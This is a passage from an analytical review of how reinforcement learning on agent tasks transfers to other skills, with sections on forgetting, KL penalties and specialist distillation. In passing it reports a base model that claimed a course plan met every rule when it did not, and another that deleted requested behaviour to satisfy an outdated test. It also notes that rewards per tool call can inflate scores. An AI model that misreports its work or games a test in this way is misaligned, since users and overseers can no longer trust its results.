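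The training also rewarded effort. The minimum reward for an attempt that met fewer than half of its criteria was 0.05 for each tool call, up to six calls, plus 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that met one criterion in ten would normally earn 0.10, but with six calls, four different tools and a normal ending it earned 0.40. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model starting more tasks, persisting with them and submitting something. In an earlier round of tests, the score in Toolathlon's office category rose from 0.0% to 16.5%, as might happen if the original model had often produced nothing that could be marked.

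The function-calling results were also mixed. The BFCL-V4 subsets for agent tasks and for long conversations rose by about five points each, while two others fell slightly. One of these, Hallucination, tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none of those available suits the request. Rewarding tool calls could plausibly weaken that restraint, although the drop was small and Mehta and colleagues give no margin of error.

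The two Surge studies trained models too different to show whether office tasks or coding tasks improve software repair more. Training on 363 office tasks raised Qwen's SWE-Bench Pro score by 5.8 points, while training on 1,700 coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's by 4.7. But Kimi already solved 60% of the tasks before training, compared with 20% for Qwen, so it had far fewer easy gains left. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on equal amounts of office work and software engineering, which Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

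### From coding to everything else

Xiaomi makes the broadest claim about transfer from code-agent training to other tasks. According to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, large-scale reinforcement learning on code-agent tasks also improved results on other agent tasks, mathematics, single-answer coding and general reasoning. The report supports this with a chart of scores in those domains and concludes that agent training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

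The report is unclear about what the model trained on before Xiaomi took these measurements. Xiaomi presents the result as the outcome of training on its whole range of agent environments. If the run included the search and tool-use tasks, better scores on those skills would not be transfer. But the coding agent's learning curve covers about 120,000 environments, the same as the number of coding tasks Xiaomi had assembled. The run was therefore probably limited to code, broadly defined to include terminal problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

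Even on that reading, the chart cannot show that code training was responsible. Further training of almost any kind might have brought out abilities that the model already had from supervised fine-tuning, as seems to have happened when researchers trained small Qwen models on mathematics. Xiaomi reports no comparison run that used the same amount of computing power on other tasks, such as search. It would also have had little need for separate teachers for search, tool use and mathematics if code training alone had brought those skills to the same level.

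In a smaller test with published figures, Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air on about 4,000 software and terminal tasks, after an earlier stage of training on tool use. Its score rose from 65.60% to 67.80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked bug reports, and from 38.76% to 40.17% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. LiveCodeBench rose by 2.28 points, while AIME 2026 fell by 0.20 and IFEval by 0.48. These results show no broad improvement, but they are only weak evidence against Xiaomi's claim. Amazon stopped the run when its computing budget ran out, and a stage that added only two points to the skill it was training could hardly add more elsewhere. The team did not measure customer service before and after this stage, and it has search results only from after it, so the effect of coding training on other agent work remains unknown.

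### Are working habits what carries over?

Both Surge studies offer the same kind of explanation, that the model learns little new knowledge about the work but gets better at carrying a task through to completion. Chang and colleagues similarly say their tool-use stage builds the habit of planning several steps, making well-formed calls, reading the results and recovering from errors. This explanation is appealing because such habits would be useful in both office work and coding.

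Surge's evidence begins with the original Kimi model's failures. Mehta and colleagues examined all 83 of its failed attempts in their own run of DeepSWE. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task, which listed 20 requirements for a web program, the model met nearly all of them but attached two functions to the wrong part of the code. That mistake caused all 16 of its failures in 137 tests. A model that fails this way mostly has the knowledge it needs.

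The team then compared the two versions' reasoning, commands and tests on the same tasks, concentrating on those that only the trained version solved. On the web program, the trained model put the two functions where the specification required them and passed all 137 tests. Another task was to write a tool to decompress files in a format for which no reference program was available. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and check that decompressing them restored the original data. Elsewhere, the original model tested only the cases that its solution already covered, while the trained model tested the examples in the instructions.

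Ritchie and colleagues found similar cases in office work and software. In a course-planning task, the original model correctly ruled out a first-year course, then put it back while repairing an overloaded semester and reported that the plan met every rule. In a software task, it first wrote the behaviour that the instructions asked for, then removed it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes. Both times, the original model was fixing one problem when it broke an instruction that it had already followed.

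The way these cases were chosen limits what they can prove. Every detailed case comes from a task that the original model failed and the trained one passed, so the original is bound to look careless and the trained model careful. The roughly 35 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the original passed and the trained model failed would be a useful check. If the trained model failed those by dropping requirements or testing too little, that would cast doubt on the explanation, but neither paper on the office run examines them. The categories are also so broad that almost any failure on a long task can count as a lost requirement or poor verification, and the researchers drew up their four categories for the office run from the same cases they used as illustrations. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, located the point where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the original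 records. However, they knew which model was which, and a blind reading would have been more convincing.

Measurements that a program made over all 731 pairs of SWE-Bench Pro attempts avoid the problem of selection:

| Behaviour in the office study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited files again after a test had passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |
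| Share of retrieved text that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines added to the code | 415.5 | 111.7 |

Office training clearly changed how the model approached software work, but it is less certain that the new habits produced the extra solutions. The share of attempts with a formal test rose by almost 36 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved rose by less than six, which means that much of the added testing cannot have changed the outcome. Neither paper on the office run reports whether attempts with tests succeeded more often than attempts without them on equally hard tasks. Ritchie and colleagues leave open the possibility that persistence, better tool use or closer attention to instructions explains part of the gain.

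In the coding study, Mehta and colleagues also attribute each new habit to a feature of the reward. They argue that partial credit teaches the model to meet every requirement, and that scoring zero for broken behaviour teaches it to protect what already works. The second link looks weak, because the original model had kept every test of existing behaviour passing in 84% of its failed DeepSWE attempts and so had little left to learn there. They also did not train comparison models with a plain pass-or-fail reward or without the penalty.

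A modest version of the explanation fits the evidence better: these models could already do most of the work but often failed near the end, and training made them more reliable. RLVR appears to do something similar in mathematics, where gains outside the trained subject come mostly from abilities the model already had. Agent tasks magnify the effect because one mistake can ruin an otherwise correct attempt. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task in only 36% of attempts. Raising 95% to 97% lifts that to 54%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a large improvement in skill, provided the model already has the knowledge to meet each requirement.

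On this account, gains should be greatest on long tasks with many requirements and smallest on questions that depend on a fact or a single insight. The published results tend to fit this prediction. Scores on tool-use tasks rose by eight to ten points in Rufus-Air, while changes in mathematics and science were close to measurement noise. But these results come from a handful of training runs, and controlled experiments on smaller models have found both gains and losses in unfamiliar environments. A model may also learn more than useful habits from a small set of tasks. When Mehta and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for a second and third pass over the same 363 office tasks, the model's attempts became less varied and its performance eventually declined, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

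## What decides whether a gain carries over?

Experiments on small models are cheap enough to repeat under different conditions, which makes them better evidence about causes than a single run of a large model. The clearest negative result comes from Meta, where Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one simulated environment at a time. They then tested it in the others. All four environments consist of text:

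- ALFWorld: household chores, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer
- WebShop: finding a product that matches a customer's request
- Sokoban: pushing a box to a target square without getting it stuck
- SciWorld: experiments in a simulated laboratory

Training on household chores raised the model's ALFWorld score by 47.2 percentage points but cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on shopping raised the WebShop score by 23.6 points but cut the ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%. These figures are averages over three runs, so chance in a single run probably doesn't explain them. The losses occurred even though the training included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

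Llama could complete almost no WebShop shopping tasks at first, so the team gave it 20 steps of training there to reach 34.4%. Household training then erased over half of this newly acquired skill. The drop in household skill is more worrying, because Llama had some of that skill without special training.

### Rich states and long plans

Training in some environments lowered performance elsewhere less than training in others did. To compare all four, Liu and colleagues used a second starting model, which also had a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning because Llama otherwise learned nothing in SciWorld. The last column below shows each model's average drop across the three environments it did not train in.

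| Training environment | Average state (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | Gain in that environment (points) | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

The team links smaller losses to the amount of information in each state, measured by the state's length, and the amount of planning a task needs, measured by the number of steps in an attempt. Every failed attempt counts as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld's states are short.

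Realism seems to matter less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, but training on ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, cut it less, to 13.0%.

Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The planning measure may also capture how difficult an environment is for this particular model more than how much planning it requires. Failures count as 50 steps, so an environment scores high if the model usually fails there. The ranking by steps is the exact reverse of the ranking by starting success rate, which was 14.1% in Sokoban, 18.0% in SciWorld, 21.9% in ALFWorld and 38.3% in WebShop. If those rates also applied to the attempts used for the step counts, successful attempts were about equally long in Sokoban (about seven steps) and WebShop (about eight).

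Another possible explanation is that the more the model learns in an environment, the more it forgets, since ALFWorld had both the largest gain and the largest losses. The team tested this with longer training. After 300 steps, Sokoban training had produced a gain of 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, with an average loss of 4.7 points, so the environment does matter. The amount of training matters too. Extra steps in SciWorld doubled the gain there to 41.8 points, while the average loss elsewhere rose from 2.2 to 4.0.

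Liu and colleagues also tested the first property by changing it. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the states, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, without changing the task or reward. They hoped the agent would learn to pick out what matters instead of memorising how one environment presents it. Roboticists similarly vary the lighting and textures of a simulator.

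The extra text raised 11 of 15 scores in untrained environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. With it, the ALFWorld score after shopping training was 17.8% instead of 10.8%, and the WebShop score after household training was 23.8% instead of 15.2%. Most scores still ended below their starting values, so the extra text reduced the damage but didn't produce a general gain. The team suggested adding, among other things, a monitor displaying a random WebShop page. If the runs later tested on shopping included such pages, some of the recovery could have come from familiarity with them. No comparable experiment changed the amount of planning, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that the evidence for planning is still only a correlation.

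### Earlier practice and step-by-step thinking

The two starting models also provide a small test of mid-training. The second model's warm-up was 100 steps of imitation on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, in a ratio of 19 to 3 to 1, with none from Sokoban. The table compares the effects of later reinforcement learning on the two models.

| Trained on | Tested on | In the warm-up? | Without warm-up (%) | With warm-up (%) |
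|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The warm-up protected the skills it covered but left the uncovered one more vulnerable. The household and shopping examples were the model's own attempts, including its failures, so even a little unfiltered practice made a skill more durable. If full-scale mid-training works the same way, a heavy emphasis on code would protect coding skill and leave other skills more vulnerable. But this extrapolates a long way from 100 steps and a single uncovered puzzle, on which the model scored below 15%.

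Step-by-step thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues repeated the training without it. After household training, the first starting model reached 77.0% on household tasks instead of 73.0%, but the second gained only 51.3 points instead of 60.6. Household training reduced shopping performance much more without thinking. Both models' WebShop scores fell to about 1%, compared with 15.2% and 30.5% with thinking. Across all the training environments, the models without thinking scored lower in 13 of 17 comparisons on untrained environments.

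The team suggests that a model trained without thinking learns shortcuts tied to one environment, such as always opening the same kind of cupboard first. But these models also had to act without thinking in the tests, where reasoning is probably most useful because the environment is unfamiliar. The paper gives no starting scores for a model with thinking switched off, so readers can't separate the effect on learning from the effect on test performance.

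### When the interface changes

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with milder results. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments: SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid to reach objects).

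Gains carried over well between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The table shows how the same model did across environments after training on each one in full.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
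| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

In *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, scores rose in 15 of the 20 cases where the model was tested in an environment it had not trained in. The average gain across all 20 was 3.4 points, compared with about 41 in the trained environments. That 3.4-point average combines large gains and large losses. The conference version of the paper describes transfer to new environments as "unstable", while the earlier version called it "weaker".

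Xi and colleagues attribute much of the variation to interfaces, meaning what the agent sees and which actions it can take. SearchQA training probably helped with shopping because both involve typing search queries. The untrained model pasted the customer's entire request into the search box, while the trained one picked out the key terms. The team argues that gains were hard to carry over to ALFWorld because it accepts only exactly worded actions and returns "Nothing happens." after every mistake. This can't be the full explanation, because scores on TextCraft rose after every kind of training, even though the team classifies it as just as strict and as also giving a reward only at the end.

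Their most specific claim is about why the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after BabyAI training. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. After reading the model's attempts, the team concluded that it had come to depend on this list and struggled without one. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%. If dependence on the list caused the larger model's decline, it is unclear why the smaller model improved.

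Liu and Sjoqvist, two Stanford students, tested the idea in a course project by training a 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI with and without the list. Both versions improved by about five points in BabyAI and neither improved in ALFWorld, so removing the list did not help. This is weak evidence, because the students trained each version only once and did not test shopping, where the collapse had occurred. Every ALFWorld score was also just 1.3%, or one game in 80, which left almost no room to detect harm.

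Training in several environments one after another worked better than the single-environment results might suggest. Across 20 ordered pairs of environments, training in the second never lowered the score in the first by more than about nine points. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly better than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score stayed at 86.3%. Training on all five environments in sequence produced results comparable to those from training on a mixture of them.

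Scores rose much less in environments the model had never trained in. Across the 20 pairs, scores in the three remaining environments averaged about 3.8 points above the original model's, hardly more than after training in one environment. Some combinations lowered scores. For example, training in ALFWorld and then WebShop cut the BabyAI score from 67.0% to 49.7%, although training in either one alone had raised it. Developers can therefore add skills one at a time without losing the earlier ones, but adding a second environment did little to improve performance in other environments.

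### The same training on different models

The two studies got opposite results for one pairing. Household training more than halved the shopping score in Meta's experiment but raised it from 28.6% to 34.3% in Xi and colleagues' experiment. A plausible reason is that the starting models differed. Meta's Llama model had gained its shopping skill in 20 steps of training, while Qwen scored 28.6% without any such training. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen on shopping until it scored 86.5%, later household training left that score almost unchanged, at 86.0%. A half-learned skill may be easier to lose than a thoroughly practised one, although the two studies also used different model families and training settings.

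Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared model families more directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. The tasks were also single-answer questions, with no agent work.

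The team's mathematical model shows how this could happen. It treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and it assumes that reinforcement learning shifts the choice towards strategies that earned rewards in training. In the simplest case, where training eliminates all other strategies and the model executes each one perfectly, the success rate on a new task becomes:

success after training = *P*(surviving and valid) / *P*(surviving)

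Here *P* is the share of the original model's attempts that used such strategies, and "valid" means that the strategy works on the new task. Suppose strategies A and C are valid, B and D are not, and training leaves only B and C. A model that originally used A, B, C and D in 10%, 10%, 30% and 50% of its attempts would succeed on the new task 40% of the time before training and 30/(10 + 30), or 75%, of the time after. A second model, with original shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, would drop from 70% to 50% on the same task after the same training.

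This fits the agent results reasonably well. In BabyAI, heading straight for the nearest suitable object is usually correct. One of the Stanford students' trained agents did much the same in ALFWorld. When asked to heat an apple, it picked up a potato from the fridge and kept trying to use that instead. But the formula is a simplification. After training, Qwen used fewer strategies per question on average (2.66, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy that did not appear among the original model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may have been rare before training, or absent.

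### What carries over within coding

Even closely related coding tasks can interfere with each other. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *HYBRID-GYM*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which makes the harness they used. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models by imitation, mostly of successful attempts by stronger models, so their results may not apply fully to reinforcement learning.

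Three earlier collections of bug-repair examples had different effects on a model's ability to write tests that expose a bug. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, which has 491 examples from 11 repositories, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6% but lowered its test-writing score from 9.0% to 2.8%. Training on R2E-Gym, with 3,321 examples from 10 repositories, also lowered the test-writing score, to 4.4%. Training on SWE-smith, with 5,016 examples from 128 repositories, raised it slightly, from 9.0% to 10.6%. The pattern suggests that variety in the training examples protects related skills, though the collections differ in other ways too.

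The team's own collection contains no bug repair or test writing. In its four exercises, the agent finds a function from a description, finds the code responsible for a reported bug, traces which functions another function calls, or rewrites a function whose body is missing. Training on 4,470 examples from 762 repositories raised the same model's scores on all three of the team's benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified (bug repair): 7.0% to 32.4%
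- SWT-Bench Verified (test writing): 9.0% to 16.9%
- Commit-0 Lite (building a software library): 8.3% to 13.5%

Part of the improvement was in basic control of the tools. The model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its SWE-bench attempts before training and in 1.8% afterwards.

Further experiments changed one feature of the training data at a time. Training on single-script problems hardly helped with repository work, even when the team placed the problems inside a dummy repository so that the agent used the same tools. Training on writing documentation for functions in real repositories helped more. Script problems give an agent no practice in finding the right file or fitting a change into existing code. This lack of practice may also limit how much agents gain from the short coding problems used in single-answer training.

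Training on longer and harder tasks helped more. Training the model to find a function from its description improved bug repair more than training it to write documentation, which in turn helped more than simple renaming. The longest quarter of the examples worked much better than the shortest quarter. But longer examples contain more text and more actions, so the model received more training from the same number of examples. Each comparison used only 50 easy bug-repair tasks, too few for small differences to mean much.

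Two other results support the idea that models learn general working habits. With 500 training examples, drawing each from a different repository worked better than drawing them all from seven, and using the test's own repositories gave no advantage. But agents also need practice with the right kind of action. When the team removed the file edits from the training examples and had the agent describe its plan in a message instead, performance on bug repair collapsed.

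### Why the results on large models look better

Surge AI, Amazon and Xiaomi reported mostly gains in models with over 100 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues saw mostly losses at 8 billion. There is little direct evidence that model size explains the difference. Xi and colleagues' 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar environments, 3.3 and 3.4 points. On single-answer problems, Tan and colleagues found that transfer from mathematics did not increase with model size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger coding model in the study by Xie and colleagues gained more in bug repair and test writing, but not in library building, and it was also the one that lost most of its test-writing skill after training on SWE-Gym. None of these studies trained small agents and agents with over 100 billion parameters on the same tasks.

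Starting skill is a stronger explanation. Surge's models already solved 20% and 60% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks before this training, so it could make existing skills more reliable, whereas Llama could do almost nothing in two of its four environments. Meta's warm-up experiment shows that a model's earlier practice affects what it later forgets, and the large models had very probably practised many kinds of agent work before the companies began measuring. But Meta varied the type of practice rather than the level of skill, and nobody has tested whether equally skilled models of different sizes forget equally little.

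The effect of task diversity is harder to judge. Surge's 363 office tasks covered 27 categories, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that a shortcut tied to one spreadsheet library would help with only a small part of such a collection. The repository experiment supports this within coding. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, adding a second training environment made almost no difference to performance in unseen ones, but two environments are far fewer than 27 categories. Surge did not train a comparison model on fewer categories.

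The training method may also limit the damage. Surge used low-rank updates, which leave the original parameters unchanged and learn a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of parameters, a rank-32 correction consists of two narrow grids with about 262,000 numbers in total, 1.6% of the original count. This restricts how training can change the model and could plausibly protect other skills, but none of these agent studies compared low-rank updates with full training.

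Finally, companies may report the results that suit them. Surge sells training data and chose which benchmarks to publish, whereas Liu and colleagues set out to study losses. Mehta and colleagues say that scores on one outside benchmark, Toolathlon, influenced their choice of starting model and of the model that wrote the imitation examples. They say that no outside score influenced the reward, the training settings, the choice of checkpoint or when to stop. This reduces the risk that they tuned the training to the tests, but it does not show how the model would have done on tests they left out. Most of their tests also resembled the training, in that they involved calling functions or typing commands, whereas Llama was trained on household chores and tested on a grid puzzle. It would be fairer to test a large model in Meta's four environments before and after its office or coding training,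 and this would cost little compared with the training itself.

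## What gets worse elsewhere, and can developers prevent it?

Small agents lost skills when researchers trained them in a single environment, and the same can happen in companies' much larger training runs. Many of the parameters that help a language model write a shell command also help it write a letter, so an update that makes one reply more probable also changes the model's replies to prompts that weren't in training. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill catastrophic forgetting, even when it is mild. The reward doesn't measure this loss, because a model that has become worse at writing letters still gets a reward of 1 for code that passes the tests.

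### A charge for drifting

One common safeguard is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each output that the new model produces, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the earlier one, then average over many outputs. The result is zero if the two models agree. Training with the penalty maximises

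average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

where β sets the price of drifting.

In the ideal solution to this trade-off, given in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(reward/β). The paper's β of 0.05 multiplies a correct answer's weight by *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. Even if the earlier model answered correctly only once in a thousand attempts, correct answers can end up with almost all of the probability. The penalty does preserve the relative probabilities of the correct answers. It applies only to the training prompts, so in a coding run it does not directly penalize a change in how the model writes a poem.

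When the team ran GRPO with and without the penalty, the balance of gains and losses was similar in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. Omitting the penalty, as developers often do in RLVR, may therefore do less harm than one would expect from the formula.

### Why a model's own attempts do less damage

The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning seems to matter more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare the methods at equal skill on the new task. On six benchmarks of older abilities, including common sense, factual knowledge and coding, scores hardly changed after reinforcement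 learning. The SFT models reached the same skill on the new task only by losing older abilities. In tool use, they kept some of those abilities at first, then lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task rose.

The team's explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning settles on one close to what the model already does. They tested this on a small image network that had to name any even digit when shown an even handwritten digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the network starts with a 60% probability of answering "4", 10% of answering "0" and 30% of answering with an odd digit. In reinforcement learning, either even answer earns the reward, so the network can drop the odd digits and keep "4" and "0" in proportion, at 86% and 14%. Its KL divergence from the starting point is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36.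 If the SFT examples happen to label every even digit "0", the network has to abandon "4" as well. It is also always right after training, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, which is over six times as large.

In that toy setting, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the team used. The size of the change in the parameters accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The team also worked out which correct labels would change the image network's outputs least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. These results suggest that forgetting depends more on the behaviour a model learns than on the algorithm that teaches it.

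Chen and colleagues found the same gap between the methods in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for the two larger models. "Loss" is the average drop on tasks the models were not trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. Negative losses are small gains.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
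| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced the damage from SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task. The decisive factor was on-policy data, meaning text the model itself writes during training. SFT still caused a lot of forgetting when it used correct answers the model had written before training, but little or none when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data.

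It is less certain that KL divergence is the underlying cause. Chen and colleagues did not always find a link between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept more of its older skills after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though its KL divergence was larger. This is weak counter-evidence because they measured divergence on the older tasks, while the claim in *RL's Razor* is about divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by more training.

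The most relevant test for agents comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which trained models to predict how two environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and τ²-Bench (customer service), would respond. Reinforcement learning again preserved knowledge and mathematical and coding ability better than SFT did.

### Limits of that protection

Reinforcement learning can still do harm. Meta's Llama agents lost skills under it even with a small KL penalty. A model can also get worse at some problems in the field it is being trained on. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in five kinds of agent work and keeping every checkpoint. In all five, other checkpoints solved some problems that the best one did not. Some of that gap must be luck, since if 100 checkpoints each have a 5% chance of answering a question, at least one will almost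 certainly answer it.

Commercial companies usually begin post-training with a large amount of SFT, a difference from these experiments that could also weaken the protection. The harm from that stage depends on where the examples come from. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen and Gemma on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma's losses were much broader, and on a set of graduate-level science questions the fine-tuned Qwen even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. Developers can also mix old examples into the new data. In the simplified mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT keeps old behaviour only in proportion to its share of the data, so a mixture with 10% old examples leaves the old behaviour a weight of 10%.

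Large-scale reinforcement learning is often not fully on-policy. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, current systems rely on large batches of partly outdated attempts to keep the hardware busy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study such methods, and they say nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

### Separate specialists, one final model

Xiaomi tries to avoid the see-saw effect by training separate specialists and then distilling them into one student on the student's own text. The student starts as the generally fine-tuned model, and the specialist in each prompt's field acts as its teacher. The full training signal for token *t* also takes account of whether the attempt succeeded:

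*A*ₜ = ln(*P*_teacher / *P*_student) + α × *A*_outcome

and training minimises the loss

−average over tokens of (*w*ₜ × *A*ₜ × ln *P*_student)

The first term of *A*ₜ is the teacher's signal, which is negative for any token to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student did. *A*_outcome is the ordinary advantage for success on the whole task, as in GRPO, and α sets its weight. The factor *w*ₜ corrects for small differences between the software that generates the text and the software that computes the update, and drops tokens where the difference is too large.

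This method scores each token separately, whereas GRPO penalises every token of a failed repair equally. The student model also generates the text itself, so it receives corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Training it only to copy perfect solutions would give it no practice at recovering from mistakes.

Averaged over the student's text, the first term equals the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. This kind of distillation is therefore a KL penalty that uses a specialist in place of the earlier model. If the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, distillation differs from the ordinary KL penalty only in that the developer can apply it to prompts from whichever field needs protecting.

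Other developers published similar pipelines in 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains an expert for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, first by SFT and then by GRPO, and distils the experts into one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, covering reasoning, agent work and tools, and preferences and safety. Because there are so many, the developers keep only one teacher on the graphics processors at a time and swap in the others as prompts require. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), four of the five specialists cover coding, terminal work or agent work, and the fifth covers general knowledge. The recipes differ in what they add to the teachers' signal. Xiaomi includes the outcome reward by default, while *Motif 3* (2026),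 which merges seven specialists, omits both that reward and the KL penalty towards an earlier model.

### What the combined model keeps

Xiaomi's report compares the student before and after distillation with the best available teacher on each benchmark. The table runs from the largest gain over that teacher to the largest loss. Its second column shows the teacher's training, and "self" means the best teacher was the student itself before distillation.

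| Benchmark | Teacher's training | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | After minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | Self | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 | +4.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | RL | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Self | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.1 | +0.9 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | RL | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
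| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | RL | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| τ²-Bench, telecoms | RL | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | RL | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Self | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 | +0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Self | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | RL | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | Self | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | −3.9 |
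| BrowseComp (web search) | SFT | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, which is a good result for a single model. But the report claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance "across all domains", and its own results contradict this. The shortfall in bug repair is only four tasks out of 500 and may be noise. The web search shortfall is harder to dismiss, because the student gained less than a third of the teacher's 9.2-point advantage.

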